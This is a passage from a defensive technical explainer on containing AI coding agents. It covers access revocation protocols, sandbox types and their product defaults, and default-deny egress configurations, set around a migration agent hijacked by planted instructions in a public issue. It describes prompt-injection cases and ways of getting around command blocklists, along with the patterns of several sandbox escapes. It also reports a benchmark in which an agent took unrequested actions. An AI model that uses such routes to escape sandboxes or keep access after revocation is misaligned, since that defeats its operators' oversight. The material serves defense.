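To isolate the effect of closure, Santos-Grueiro compared PORTICO with an otherwise identical system that never revoked anything. Both started with the same permissions and issued the same grants at the same turns. In ten runs, both systems completed every task within its limits. The agent then tried to read the temporary file again. PORTICO rejected all ten attempts, while the other system permitted all ten. In six further cases, a script tried to make a forbidden write through an old handle. PORTICO executed none of these writes, and the other system executed all six. The results were the same in six cases where a live model, Qwen3-Coder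 30B, received a planted instruction to reuse its access to change files, alter Git data or contact a network host.

These results are nearly inevitable because the comparison system lacks the one feature being tested. They confirm that PORTICO works as designed, but they cannot show how often agents would misuse old access. Repeated runs of one scenario are also not independent evidence. In another comparison, a system that still showed the agent a broad list of possible actions, but applied PORTICO's checks before executing them, also prevented all six stale effects. The protection therefore seems to come from rejecting old handles, not from hiding actions from the agent.

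Taking access back can leave tasks unfinished. On 37 coding tasks that often needed extra files, PORTICO completed 161 of 185 runs, compared with 180 under a fixed list of permissions. In further tests on real Python projects, it completed 31 of 42, while a system that kept its grants completed all 42. Some contracts closed access too early or gave the agent no way to get it back, and some agents did not ask again. An agent that stops short is safer than one that keeps all its access, but developers who regularly find work unfinished may turn the monitor off.

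PORTICO's guarantee holds only if every tool call passes through PORTICO and its catalogue correctly describes what each call does. The guarantee does not cover a shell command that opens a file by another route. Santos-Grueiro did not test databases, so the company would have to write and check its own catalogue entries before PORTICO could govern access to a second table. A write that PORTICO permits just before closure can take effect just afterwards unless something checks the handle again immediately before the write takes effect.

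### Work that outlives its credential

The delay between permission and effect grows when work passes through several services. Suppose by 02:04 the migration agent has asked a second agent to run the tests and has used its own token to get a narrower one for that agent. It has also queued 40 jobs, each to fill the new column for some customers. The database has accepted one job but not finished it.

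Revoking an agent's token may not stop any of the work the agent has already handed off. A second agent has its own token, and whether that token also fails depends on the issuer. A program that processes queued tasks logs in with its own account. A database needs no further credential to finish a job it has accepted.

*Authorization Revocation for Long-Running AI Agents* (Zhu and Wang, 2026) proposes a protocol for establishing when work has actually lost its authority. The protocol starts from the authorization root, the original grant from which an agent's other access derives. A root is quiescent when no remaining job, token or message can use it to cause a new effect, and the system has accounted for everything that the services accepted under it before closing. Other work can continue while a root is quiescent.

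Every root has a version number, called an epoch. The protocol begins with a cut, a single permanent step in which a central ledger retires the current version, say version 7. The same step fixes the list of services involved and the list of messages they have already sent each other under version 7. From then on, nobody can issue or delegate new access under that version. Work that already has access can still reach a service, because the ledger cannot change every service at the same instant.

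Each provider (a service that can carry out protected operations) therefore installs its own barrier, after which it refuses any operation that relies on version 7. Suppose the database receives the cut and installs its barrier at 02:04:12. It rejects a job that arrives at 02:04:15. If it accepted another at 02:04:10, after the cut but before the barrier, that job remains valid and the database must issue a receipt for it. Each provider compares operations only with its own barrier, so the protocol does not depend on synchronized clocks.

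Messages in transit need separate accounting. The agent's service can truthfully report that it has nothing left to send, and the queue can truthfully report that it is empty, while a job is on its way from one to the other. Every message therefore has a unique identifier and must end in exactly one way. The receiver accepts it as a job that the protocol tracks, a barrier rejects it, or it expires under an enforced deadline. The protocol requires

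π(O) = T = π(B)

Here T is the list of messages fixed at the cut, O is the set of sending records, and B is the set of records of how messages ended. The function π maps each record to the message it concerns, so the lists can be compared. Matching totals would not be enough, because one lost message and one duplicate would cancel out.

The protocol then returns one of three verdicts. It returns "quiescent" only if every provider has installed its barrier and the records account for every job and message. It returns "not quiescent" if it finds something still live, such as an open job, even when other evidence is missing. It returns "indeterminate" if it finds nothing live but cannot rule out that something is, perhaps because a provider does not answer. A verdict of "not quiescent" or "indeterminate" can change to "quiescent" only with new evidence, however long the protocol waits.

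Zhu and Wang tested a working version with 17 cases, and all 17 had the outcome that they had specified:

| Situation | Cases | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Cancellation only | 2 | Late operation accepted |
| Cut without a barrier | 1 | Late operation accepted; not quiescent |
| Cut and barrier | 2 | Late operation rejected; quiescent |
| Restart, or a process with old data | 2 | Late operation rejected; quiescent |
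| Work moved to another valid root | 1 | Quiescent |
| Operations accepted before the barrier, with receipts | 1 | Quiescent |
| Job or message still open | 2 | Not quiescent |
| Provider that reveals too little, or missing barrier | 2 | Indeterminate |
| Invalid retries, permissions or records | 4 | Invalid attempts rejected |

In each of the first three rows, a worker process had already scheduled the operation, and it acknowledged the cancellation before attempting the operation. The cut alone did not change the result, but adding the barrier did. For the migration, recording in Vault that the grant has ended therefore does not protect the customers table until the database enforces the change.

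The tests provide little evidence about real deployments because they ran on local software, used harmless records in place of real effects, and contacted no cloud service or remote agent. A separate checker agreed with all 17 results and rejected 44 altered records, but Zhu and Wang also wrote the checker. The tests also don't show that existing databases, queues or code hosts can supply the barriers and receipts. Zhu and Wang's proof that the protocol never wrongly reports "quiescent" holds only if the list of services is complete. If a developer forgot to list a scheduled job, the protocol could certify a root as quiescent while the job can still use it.

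### Agents with more than one source of access

An agent that depends on a revoked grant may also have access from elsewhere. Suppose the company's release agent, which publishes new versions of its software, uses the same testing agent as the migration. The testing agent passes its results to a reporting agent:

```
company → migration agent → testing agent → reporting agent
company → release agent   → testing agent
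```

If the company withdraws the migration agent's delegation to the testing agent, a system that cuts off everything below that point would also stop the release. VERA removes access only from agents that have no other valid path from the company. Liu and colleagues write the set of agents that lose access as

T(e, G) = reach(G) \ reach(G \ {e})

G is the graph of delegations, e is the withdrawn delegation, and reach(G) is the set of agents connected to the company by some path. The backslash means "without". In this example, the testing and reporting agents remain reachable through the release agent, so T is empty. Without the release agent's delegation, T would contain both.

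A system can also revoke too little. If another organisation runs the reporting agent, a search of the company's own records won't find it, so VERA uses signed records of each delegation that another organisation can check. Withdrawing two delegations at once can cause a less obvious error. Two paths lead to the testing agent, and it loses access only if both are removed. A program that calculates the effect of each withdrawal separately on the original graph still finds the other path each time, so when it merges the answers it revokes no agents in this case. In tests on nearly 40,000 randomly chosen sets of delegations, this shortcut missed at least one agent about 21% of the time.

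Liu and colleagues also ran 25 combinations of workflow and input in LangGraph, of which 13 included an agent with more than one source of access. They withdrew 320 delegations to agents that had another valid path to access. VERA preserved the agent's access in every case, while cutting off everything below the delegation always removed it. As with PORTICO, this result follows from the definitions. Liu and colleagues used their own workflows, so 13 of 25 is weak evidence of how common shared agents are. VERA only works out who should lose access, and another system must deliver that decision to the services.

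The formula assumes that any one path is enough, but if the testing agent needs permission from both the migration agent and the release agent, losing either should stop it. Zhu and Wang's protocol handles both arrangements by listing each minimal set of roots that would be sufficient. Listing {A} and {B} separately means that either root is enough, while {A, B} means that the agent needs both. If the testing agent started a job under root A, the protocol lets it finish under root B only after a new authorization decision, and the system has to record the switch for that exact operation.

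An agent with a valid second path can still be unsafe. If the testing agent has read the stranger's issue, its context may contain the planted instructions, and it could follow them with the access it gets from the release agent. In that case the company should revoke the testing agent itself, with all of its paths, and accept that the release will be late.

To revoke access correctly, a system must also keep enough information about who granted what. In *ResidualAuth*, Choi, Jeong and colleagues (2026) compare two cases in which an agent is allowed to export data. In the first, its permission comes only through its manager's agent. In the second, the organisation has also granted it permission directly. In both cases the agent can do the same things today, but if the organisation revokes the manager's grant, the agent may still export data only in the second case. A table of current permissions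 cannot distinguish the two cases.

Choi and colleagues prove that this record takes much more storage than a list of who has access now. For N agents and r kinds of permission, storage grows in proportion to rN without revocation and to rN² with it. Both amounts are small for the company's handful of agents. It matters more that software, rather than a language model, keeps the record. When four models received short extracts from the history of grants for 16 pairs of such situations, each judged at most two pairs correctly. When they also received the correct decision from a trusted record, each got 15 or 16 pairs right.

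### Shared limits and unknown outcomes

Checking whether a grant is still valid doesn't show how much of it the agents have already used. In the earlier case, where two agents share permission to buy one item, Zhou and Zhang require the system to check the remaining quantity and reserve it in one indivisible step, so that the agents can't both reserve the last item. If the user then revokes the grant, the system can check the reservations to see which purchases may already be under way.

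Copying an agent can break such a limit without any delegation. *Authorization for Self-Modifying AI Agent Populations* (Zhu and Wang, 2026) describes an agent that may spend 100 units and creates two modified successors. If each inherits the full grant, together they can spend 200. The paper proposes dividing the remaining budget among the successors and disabling the original in the same step. Every later operation must include a check for whether the company has revoked an ancestor's grant, because a copy that was offline during the revocation may return with a stored permission. Restoring an older version of an agent must not restore its old permissions or spent budget.

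A harder case is when nobody knows whether an operation happened. For example, an agent sends a purchase request, the connection times out, and the user revokes the grant. Zhou and Zhang point out that the revocation blocks a second attempt but does not show whether the service completed the first. They would keep the item reserved until the service reports what happened, because treating it as unspent could allow a second purchase.

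The same thing can happen if the migration agent loses its connection just after telling the database to commit script 114. If the commit succeeded and the script converts prices to cents, running it again would corrupt every price. Services often prevent this by giving each operation an identifier and ignoring repeats. But an agent may respond to the timeout by changing its plan, for example by splitting the script in two. Those requests would have new identifiers, so the service would not ignore them. The developer should therefore check in the database whether the script finished before letting any agent try again.

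### What no revocation can undo

Revocation limits only future actions. If an agent has already read two hundred customers' addresses, the addresses remain in its context and perhaps in saved transcripts. PORTICO removes the handle to a file, but the file's contents stay in the model's context. Ending the session stops the agent from using the addresses again, but any copy it sent elsewhere still exists.

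A delivered message can't be taken back either. The developer can delete the public comment, but not the notification emails that the code host may have sent or the copies that readers made. Rotating the database password makes any copies of it useless, but the developer can't do the same for customers' addresses. That is a reason to worry more about an agent that can read those addresses than about one that can leak a replaceable password.

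Revoking access does not undo changes that have already been committed. Restoring a backup can reverse a bad migration, but it also removes any orders customers placed after the backup was made. Zhu and Wang treat such a repair as a new operation that needs its own authorization. A payment or email triggered by the changed data may be impossible to undo.

### Revoking the migration agent's access

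The developer who receives the alert at 02:04 should take these steps in this order:

1. Disable the agent in Vault and end tonight's grant, including its right to delegate. This has to happen before any rotation, because an agent that can still read the password from Vault could fetch the new one. An automatic seal like Svault's could do part of this before anyone wakes up.
2. Block the existing credentials at the services. Lock the database account and end its open sessions, which makes PostgreSQL undo any transaction that has not committed. Then revoke the repository token. If the code host checks only signatures, block the agent's account there too, or the token will work until 02:15.
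3. Stop the agent's process and any agent working for it, and keep their logs. The company should put the first three steps in one script, because the outsider can use the password while the developer types.
4. Rotate the database password and any other secret that the agent could read, whether or not it appeared in the comment. Store the new values only in the broker, and leave the account locked until the remaining work is under control.
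5. Find the work that the agent left behind. Remove its jobs from the queue, revoke the tokens derived from its own, and ask each service what it has already accepted. Let the testing agent continue for the release only if it has not read the issue. If a service cannot answer, treat the result as indeterminate and keep that service closed to the job.
6. Establish whether script 114 committed and whether the agent opened the pull request. Nobody should retry either one until this is clear.
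7. Delete the comment, repair the table if necessary, and find out whose data the agent or the outsider read. Run the migration again only under a new grant, after removing the planted text from the material that the agent will read.

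## What does a sandbox restrict when an agent runs commands?

A sandbox is an environment, enforced by the operating system or a virtual machine, that limits what an agent's commands, and the programs they start, can read, write and contact. Scopes, approvals and revocation limit what an agent can ask a service to do, but they do little about a command already running on the company's machine. Suppose the developer has approved script 114 and the agent runs "make migrate". That command starts other programs, which can open files and network connections without going through the broker or the judge.

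### Why a shell differs from a named tool

A named tool performs one kind of operation. "Open pull request" takes a repository, a title and some text, and the code behind it does nothing else. A shell, the program that runs typed commands, can start any program on the machine. For the migration, one command might start all of these:

```
agent's software
└─ shell
   └─ make, which reads its steps from the Makefile
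      ├─ Python, which runs a script from the project
      │  └─ packages that the script loads
      └─ database client, which runs script 114
```

When an agent runs a migration through a Makefile, it chooses only the first command. Colleagues wrote the Makefile, outside developers wrote most of the packages, and the agent may have recently edited the migration's Python script. All these programs normally have the developer's environment variables and file access, so a package could read the payment key in the .env file even though the migration never uses it. An agent with a shell can therefore use nearly every credential that the developer's account can reach.

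### Why the text of a command is not enough

Many agents check a command's text before running it, some by comparing it with a list of forbidden commands. A disguised command can get around such a list, as in Jing's tests. *The Balkanization of Execution-Security Research for AI Coding Agents* (Rashidi, 2026) reviews a study that measured this problem. The study's system, ShellSieve, had a language model propose ways around 1,709 real lists from GitHub and ran the proposals in a sandbox to see if they worked. Between 69.0% and 98.6% of the lists were fragile, depending on the type of workaround. An attacker needs only one workaround that succeeds, though these results don't show how often an agent would get around a list by accident.

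A list of permitted commands has a different weakness. It identifies programs by name, but what a program does also depends on the files and settings it reads. In January 2026, Pillar Security disclosed a flaw of this kind in Cursor, a code editor with a built-in agent. According to Docker, which sells a sandbox for agents, planted text could make the agent change some settings without asking the developer. A harmless command that the developer then approved would run the attacker's code. Cursor has fixed the flaw, and its documentation now describes the list as best-effort.

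A better checker could also read the Makefile and the scripts, but no program can work out what every other program will do just by reading its code. A script may also download more code after the check. Lists of commands still save developers from repeatedly approving the same harmless command, and NVIDIA considers them a useful backup in case the sandbox is misconfigured.

Programs open files and network connections by making system calls, which are requests to the kernel, the core of the operating system. The kernel can check each request when a program makes it, no matter what started the program, so a sandbox doesn't have to predict what a command will do. On Linux, these restrictions also apply to every process that a sandboxed process starts, and the new process cannot remove them. A check inside the agent's software covers only the first command, not the processes that command starts.

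The kernel therefore meets two of the three conditions for a reference monitor, because the requests pass through it and an ordinary program cannot alter it. It fails the third because it has too much code for anyone to verify fully. Stronger sandboxes reduce how much of the host's kernel a restricted program can reach.

### Four types of isolation

The lightest sandboxes apply operating-system rules to an ordinary process. On macOS, Seatbelt does this. On Linux, Landlock limits which files and network ports a process can use, seccomp limits which system calls it can make, and bubblewrap gives it a restricted view of the disk. The process shares the host's kernel and installed programs, so developers can use their existing tools, but they need to adjust the rules when, for example, a compiler fails because it can't write to its temporary folder. VirtusLab, a software consultancy that compared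 local sandboxing tools, warns that most tools of this type don't isolate the network.

A container gives a process its own files, process list and network settings. The files come from an image, a packaged set of programs that somebody has to build and update. The process can't see the host's files unless someone shares a folder. But the container still uses the host's kernel, so a flaw in the kernel or in the container software can let a program escape. Rashidi cites a 2024 flaw in runc, the software that starts many containers. The flaw let a specially made container reach the host's files. He also describes SandboxEscapeBench, a test in which capable models could find and exploit known weaknesses that its designers had put into containers.

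A user-space kernel, such as Google's gVisor, is a second kernel that runs as an ordinary program and handles the sandboxed program's system calls. The sandboxed program therefore has much less direct contact with the host's kernel. System calls are slower, and some build tools fail because they depend on details that gVisor handles differently. NVIDIA prefers this arrangement to a fully shared kernel but thinks it may protect less than a virtual machine.

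A small virtual machine, or microVM, has its own kernel but shares the physical hardware and the hypervisor, the software that divides the hardware between virtual machines. An attacker who breaks the microVM's kernel still has to get past the hypervisor to reach the host, unless a shared folder provides an easier way. A microVM needs hardware support and its own memory, and somebody has to maintain or clean up its disk.

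Wang and Zheng (2026), in *Sandlock*, give approximate startup times for each type:

| Type | What it shares with the host | Example | Startup |
|---|---|---|---|
| Operating-system rules | Kernel, installed programs, permitted files | Sandlock | 6 ms |
| Operating-system rules | Kernel, installed programs, permitted files | bubblewrap | 30 ms |
| Container | Kernel, shared folders | Docker without administrator rights | 300 ms |
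| User-space kernel | Kernel, through fewer direct calls | gVisor | 200 ms |
| MicroVM | Hardware, hypervisor, shared folders | Firecracker | 100 ms |

The paper describes its measurements only for Sandlock and for Docker with administrator rights, so the other figures are rough guides. Still, in these figures the sandbox with the strongest separation is not the slowest to start.

These delays matter if every command gets a new sandbox. Running a hundred short commands in new Docker containers would add about 30 seconds. If the agent does the whole job in one container, the delay is 0.3 seconds, which is shorter than many calls to a language model. For one migration a night, the company can ignore startup time and choose the strongest separation it can maintain, which is probably a microVM.

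### How Sandlock works

Sandlock applies operating-system rules without administrator rights, and it can also enforce some rules that depend on what a program is doing. Wang and Zheng divide the rules by when the information needed to apply them is available. The folders a command may write to are known before it starts, so the kernel can enforce that rule on its own. But whether a web request would read a record or delete it is known only when the program makes the request.

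Sandlock starts a command in these steps:

1. It creates a process for the command and holds it before it runs any of the command's code.
2. The process takes on Landlock's rules for files, ports and communication with other processes, and then a seccomp filter for system calls.
3. A supervisor outside the sandbox connects to the filter, and only then does the command start.
4. The kernel decides most system calls by itself. It pauses those that need a further decision, such as a connection to a particular host, and notifies the supervisor.
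5. The supervisor copies the destination address from the program's memory, checks the copy, and makes the connection itself if the rules allow it.

The last step prevents a race. If the supervisor approved the program's original request, the kernel would read the address from memory again, and another part of the program could have changed it by then. Jing's gate had the same weakness when an agent replaced an approved script before running it. Sandlock refuses any operation it cannot check safely, and it will not start on a Linux version that lacks the features it needs.

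The supervisor can also tighten the rules during a run, for example by letting a command download packages and then cutting off the network when the tests start. Wang and Zheng warn that the new program's name is only a signal that a phase has ended, since hostile code can rename a program. Cutting off the network protects the company even if someone has renamed the test runner, provided it happens before hostile code runs.

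A sandbox can put file changes into a separate layer, which the company can inspect and then keep or discard. As with Caper, discarding these changes does not undo a change to the production database.

Sandlock can divide a task into stages, each with its own restrictions. One stage could read the stranger's issue without secrets or network access and pass on the name of the faulty column. The next could connect to the database without receiving the issue. Sandlock does not check what passes between stages, so the first stage could pass on a planted instruction instead of a column name. The company would have to check that the first stage's output names an existing column.

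Wang and Zheng ran ten checks on Sandlock, covering file access, network access, separation between stages, and limits on memory and processes. Sandlock allowed or blocked each action as the rules required. This shows that it works in ordinary cases, but the checks don't include attempts to escape the sandbox.

In tests on a six-core computer, Sandlock added about 5 ms to a trivial command, while the same command took roughly 44 times as long in Docker. Redis, a database that keeps its data in memory, handled 75,200 write requests per second in Sandlock and 75,500 without it, a difference within the normal variation between runs. In Docker, Redis reached about 76% of its normal speed.

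The Redis test used only Sandlock's default static rules, so it gives little evidence of how much the supervisor slows a program. When the supervisor had to handle each network message, a short exchange took 55 microseconds instead of 20, compared with 19 in Docker. The delay is negligible for an agent that waits seconds for a model, but it might matter for a program that sends thousands of small messages. Wang works for Multikernel Technologies, which publishes Sandlock, so independent tests would be useful.

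Sandlock doesn't protect against flaws in the shared kernel. Its memory limit counts requests for memory and can miss some growth, so it works better against accidental overuse than against a deliberate attack. Wang and Zheng recommend microVMs when hostile programs from different customers share a machine.

### Keeping secrets out

A sandbox has to restrict access to both files and the network. Anthropic explains that a hijacked agent with unrestricted network access can send out any SSH key it can read, and one that can change files freely can escape the sandbox and gain network access. But network limits are never perfect, so it is safest to keep secrets out of the sandbox.

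The company should start with an empty set of environment variables and add only what the task needs, as NVIDIA recommends. Removing known secrets from the developer's usual set is riskier, because a secret with an unexpected name will remain. The sandbox should also hide the developer's home directory, which holds keys and saved logins. A program that needs a home directory can have an empty one.

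Claude Code can protect a credential by removing the variable or blocking the file that contains it, or by masking the credential. With masking, commands receive a placeholder, and a proxy inserts the real value into requests to permitted hosts, much as Agent Vault does. If Claude Code is set to mask only part of a file but cannot find the secret there, it leaves the real file readable by default, according to Anthropic. On macOS, Claude Code blocks a masked file completely, so programs that need it to log in stop working.

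If a broker holds the secrets, its memory needs protection too. Svault's background program runs under the same user account as the agent, and some systems let a process read the memory of another process under the same account. Any process under that account may also be able to send the broker requests through its socket, a local connection point that often appears as a file. The company should run the broker under another account or outside the virtual machine. The sandbox should contain at most a socket that accepts limited requests and can't be used to change the broker's rules or list its secrets.

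Access to a socket can be as powerful as access to the secret behind it. Docker's sandbox forwards a socket connection to the program that holds the developer's SSH keys so that the agent can push code. Code in the sandbox cannot copy a key, but while the sandbox is running, it can use the key to log in wherever the network rules allow. Access to a socket that controls the host's container software is more dangerous, because a program could use it to start a container with access to the host's whole disk. According to Docker's *Security model*, each sandbox avoids this risk by running its own container software with no connection to the host's.

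Another method is to use secrets during setup and remove them before the agent starts. According to OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security*, the cloud version of Codex has a setup phase that can use the network and the configured secrets to install packages. The software then removes the secrets, and the agent works offline unless the user has enabled internet access. This works for a token that downloads private packages, but not for the database password, which the migration needs during the work phase. During setup, an installer may still save a copy of the token in a file, and a malicious package, such as those that carried Shai-Hulud 2, can steal it.

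NVIDIA also recommends deleting the sandbox after each task or rebuilding it regularly. Otherwise cached credentials and old code accumulate, and a hijacked agent can find secrets from jobs that ended weeks ago.

### What the migration command can see

For the nightly job, the company could run the whole agent in a microVM with a fresh copy of the project. A database proxy outside the machine would hold the password and accept only script 114, while the broker for the repository would open the pull request. "make migrate" would then have this access:

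| Item | On the machine now | In the sandbox |
|---|---|---|
| Project files | Original, can change | Private copy, can change |
| Approved script 114 | Can change | Can read |
| .env file with the payment key | Can read | Absent |
| SSH keys and cloud logins | Can read | Absent |
| Database password | In a variable | Absent; held by the proxy |
| Repository token | In a variable | Absent; held by the broker |
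| Payment key | In a variable | Absent |
| Memory and control sockets of the proxy and broker | May be within reach | Out of reach |

The command's environment variables could be as simple as this:

```
PATH=/usr/bin:/bin
HOME=/work/home
DATABASE_HOST=migration-proxy
DATABASE_NAME=production
MIGRATION=114
```

If a careless agent prints these variables to investigate a failed connection, it reveals no passwords or keys. A stranger who asks for the variables in an issue gets the same five lines. The agent also cannot use the payment key to fill in missing records, because the key is not on the machine.

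Without a suitable database proxy, the company could give the command the password to a temporary account. A leak would expose only that password, which stops working after the run, but until then the command would have all the account's rights over the customers table. The sandbox can block connections to the database, but if it allows them, only the account's permissions or a proxy can limit what the command does there.

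### Files that leave the sandbox

A sandboxed program may cause harm outside the sandbox without breaking out if a developer later runs a file it has changed. Suppose the agent can write to the company's original project folder, and planted instructions lead it to add a step to the Makefile. The sandbox limits the harm the step can do there, but when a developer later runs "make" in the same folder, the step runs with the developer's full access.

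In July 2026, Pillar Security published several ways to escape the sandboxes of four coding agents. According to Docker, they all followed roughly the same pattern, in which a program wrote a file inside the sandbox and a tool outside later trusted it. Git hooks, which are scripts that Git runs automatically, are a particular risk because changes to them do not appear in the usual list of changed files.

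Agents can protect some of these files. Claude Code prevents sandboxed commands from changing its own settings and the project's Git hooks, and Codex makes the whole .git folder read-only. NVIDIA would block an agent from changing its own configuration even with the user's approval. But no fixed list can protect every file that will later run, because an agent sometimes has good reason to edit one, such as a Makefile. In Docker's clone mode, the agent works on a private copy of the folder, which is safer than sharing the original as long as someone reviews the changes before running them.

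### The defaults in four products

Sandboxes differ considerably in their default behavior. The table compares Claude Code, the local version of Codex, Docker Sandboxes and Cortex Code, a coding agent from the data company Snowflake. The dates are those of the documentation.

| Product and date | On by default? | What it covers | Can a command run on the host? | Empty list of allowed network destinations |
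|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code, 21 October 2026 | No | Shell commands and the processes they start | Yes, after the usual permission check | New hosts need a decision |
| Codex, 7 June 2026 | Yes | Commands and the processes they start | Yes, with approval | Network is off; if on with its proxy, nothing gets out |
| Docker Sandboxes, 1 June 2026 | Yes, for agents started in it | The whole agent, in a microVM | No; its shell is inside the microVM | Nothing gets out |
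| Cortex Code, 4 June 2026 | No; experimental | Shell commands | Yes, with approval | Everything gets out |

The last column is the easiest to misread. In Snowflake's *Cortex Code CLI sandbox*, an empty list of allowed domains permits every domain the user has not blocked. In Docker's *Isolation layers*, an ordinary connection gets out only if a rule permits it. A developer who moves an empty list from Docker to Snowflake could therefore open the network completely. In Codex, the list of domains applies only when the proxy is running, so turning on network access without the proxy gives commands unrestricted access.

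If the list of allowed hosts is empty, Claude Code prompts the user about new hosts or, in automatic mode, has the judge review them. A stricter setting blocks all unlisted hosts. If the user has turned off permission checks, commands can reach new hosts unless the stricter setting is on.

By default, commands in Claude Code's sandbox can read almost the whole disk, including credential files, and commands in Cortex Code's sandbox can read any path the user has not blocked. Turning on either sandbox therefore does not by itself hide the payment key. In a Docker sandbox, by contrast, the host's environment variables and secrets are unavailable unless someone passes them in, according to a University of Cambridge guide.

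Claude Code's sandbox also does not restrict the agent's built-in file and web tools, local MCP servers or hooks. If the user blocks commands from reading the .env file, the agent's file-reading tool can still open it unless a separate permission rule forbids that. Pirch and colleagues point out that a sandbox is effective only if every relevant action passes through it. Anthropic recommends running the whole Claude Code process in a container or a similar boundary to cover these tools, servers and hooks.

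The option to run a command on the host is a serious problem for the migration. Most database programs ignore proxy settings, so they cannot connect from Claude Code's sandbox, even to a permitted database. "make migrate" would fail, and Claude might propose rerunning it outside the sandbox. In automatic mode the judge would decide, and it might well approve because the user did ask for a migration. Every script and package the command uses would then have the account's full access.

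If the developer once chose "don't ask again" for a command, the saved rule also lets Claude rerun it outside the sandbox without a prompt. Claude Code also runs commands without a sandbox if the sandbox cannot start, for instance because a required program is missing. Both behaviours avoid interrupting a developer's work, but neither suits a production job. The company should turn off reruns outside the sandbox, make Claude Code stop when the sandbox is unavailable, and provide a database connection that works inside it. It should also leave the list of commands excluded from the sandbox empty, because a broad entry could let the agent write a script and then run it on the host.

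Codex has safer defaults for shell commands and Docker covers more of the agent, but this comparison may soon be out of date. Codeminer42's *Everything You Need to Know About Docker AI Sandboxes* describes a February 2026 version that allowed all network traffic by default, the opposite of the June setting. The company should test its installed version by trying to read a harmless file outside the project and connect to a host that is not on the allowed list.

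### Isolation and access control studied apart

Rashidi reviewed 39 papers, published between 2023 and 2026, on the safety of running agents' commands. Five mainly concerned isolation, and six concerned access control, including Santos-Grueiro's PORTICO. None of these 11 compared an isolation system with an access control system on the same attacks. A company therefore cannot tell from these papers whether it would gain more from a sandbox or from narrower permissions, or how much each adds to the other.

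A sandbox and a database proxy should complement each other, because the sandbox can block a shell command that bypasses PORTICO, and the proxy can refuse queries that the sandbox would let through. Jing's experiment gives some direct support for this, because adding a sandbox to the policy gate stopped most of the disguised attacks that had got past the gate alone.

Rashidi also criticizes the papers on isolation and access control for not testing their systems with the workarounds that ShellSieve found, although those workarounds defeat most real lists of forbidden commands. The omission matters more for systems that check commands than for a microVM, which doesn't depend on recognizing the command.

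Nearly all this work also assumes that someone has written the right rules. Even a perfect sandbox will expose the payment key if a developer shares the folder that contains it. An agent can also exceed its task through permitted actions. In one benchmark that Rashidi reviews, Claude Code took no unrequested actions when the prompt stated the authorized scope, but took them in 17.1% of cases when researchers removed that statement. A sandbox would not prevent an unrequested action, such as switching off a failing test in the project, if it used only permitted files.

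Rashidi's search was not exhaustive, and he put each paper in only one category even when it covered several. He may therefore have missed a direct comparison, though the gap among the 11 papers is clear. He confirmed the papers' titles and authors but did not repeat their experiments. He proposes testing a few isolation systems and a few access-control systems against the same attacks to see whether they stop the same ones.

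## What does blocking outbound traffic by default add?

Egress is the network traffic that leaves the environment where the agent's commands run. A default-deny egress rule blocks all of it except connections to an allowlist of destinations. Stealing data requires both access to the data and a way to send it out. The migration agent needs access to the customers table, but it doesn't need to reach most of the internet. If the stranger's issue tricks the agent into trying to upload the table to his server, the connection still fails, because the rule applies whether or not the agent has been tricked.

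### The lethal trifecta

Willison (2025), in *The lethal trifecta for AI agents*, warns against giving an agent three things at once: private data, exposure to untrusted content, and a way to communicate externally. An agent with all three can follow a stranger's instructions to collect private data and send it out. One of his examples is similar to the migration. GitHub's official MCP server let an agent read public issues, which anyone can write. The agent could also read private repositories and open pull requests that exposed their contents.

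This kind of theft requires private data, untrusted text and external communication, so removing any one of them stops it. The agent needs the private data because its job is to change the customers table. A developer could rewrite the issue before the agent reads it, but the agent would still read untrusted text in package documentation, test output and whatever customers have typed into the database. Default-deny egress restricts external communication but doesn't remove it completely, because the agent still has to open a pull request.

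Willison reports that vendors fixed almost all of the published attacks promptly, usually by closing the route the data took. He distrusts products that claim to detect 95% of attacks, which he considers a failing grade in web security. A firewall can block outbound traffic without recognising the attack, so it still works when an attacker rewords their instructions to avoid detection. NVIDIA lists egress control, which restricts outbound traffic, as one of three mandatory measures for coding agents. It also makes it harder for an attacker to open a remote shell, which would let them run commands on the company's machine.

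### One way out

A developer at the software consultancy INNOQ built a small version for a virtual machine on a Mac, using the Linux firewall nftables and the Squid proxy. The article *I sandboxed my coding agents. Now I control their network* gives the full configuration.

The build removes every direct route to the internet. A firewall in the virtual machine drops any outgoing traffic that no rule permits. Adapted to the migration, with invented addresses, the rules could look like this:

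```
chain output {
  type filter hook output priority 0; policy drop;
  oif "lo" accept                            # within the machine
  ct state established accept                # replies to the host
  ip daddr 10.0.0.2 tcp dport 8888 accept    # web proxy
  ip daddr 10.0.0.3 tcp dport 5432 accept    # database proxy
}
```

The words "policy drop" make this a default-deny rule. A program that ignores the HTTPS_PROXY setting and tries to connect directly gets no answer.

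Squid runs outside the virtual machine and is the only exit for web traffic. To open an HTTPS connection through it, a program sends a CONNECT request with the name and port of the host it wants. Squid then applies its access rules from top to bottom:

```
acl sandbox src 10.0.0.5
acl allowed dstdomain "/etc/squid/allowed.txt"
acl SSL_ports port 443
acl CONNECT method CONNECT

http_access deny CONNECT !SSL_ports
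http_access allow sandbox CONNECT allowed
http_access deny all
```

These rules let the virtual machine connect only to the hosts named in allowed.txt, and only on port 443, the usual port for HTTPS.

Programs normally find a host's numerical address through the Domain Name System (DNS). With a proxy they don't have to, because the CONNECT request contains the host's name and the proxy can look it up. The firewall rules above therefore permit no DNS queries, and the database proxy's name and address can go in a file on the virtual machine. INNOQ's original rules let the machine query any DNS server, but the author wants to tighten them because a query can carry data out. GitHub's *Security Architecture* documents a firewall that lets agents in GitHub's build system query only a few trusted DNS servers.

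A proxy that looks up names can also check the addresses they lead to. *Permission Denied* (Davidovich, Amar and colleagues, 2026) tested coding agents behind a proxy that refuses a permitted name if it leads to a private address or to the cloud metadata service, from which a program on a rented machine can often get credentials. Sandlock, the sandbox described earlier, looks up each permitted name once at the start and keeps the address, so changing where the name points has no effect during the run. Because Sandlock looks up names in advance, Wang and Zheng don't allow entries that cover all of a domain's subdomains.

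Squid logs every refused request, and INNOQ's author uses the log to decide which hosts to add to the allowlist. It also helps if the proxy refuses quickly. The proxy in *Avalon-M1* (2026), a paper on reinforcement learning, returns an error with the reason, so an installer fails at once instead of waiting for an answer.

The block on outbound traffic also has to hold when part of the system fails. If Squid crashes in GitHub's design, a firewall on the host still blocks direct traffic, so the agent loses its connection. The same firewall covers any containers that the agent starts. INNOQ's firewall rules are inside the virtual machine and disappear when it restarts. The author added a service that reloads them and shows a flashing warning if this fails. A colleague suggested cutting off the network instead, but that made the virtual machine unreachable, because the author connects to it over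 the network. Davidovich and colleagues try forbidden connections before each run and discard the run if one succeeds. This would suit the migration better, because nobody would be watching for a warning at two in the morning.

### What the proxy can see

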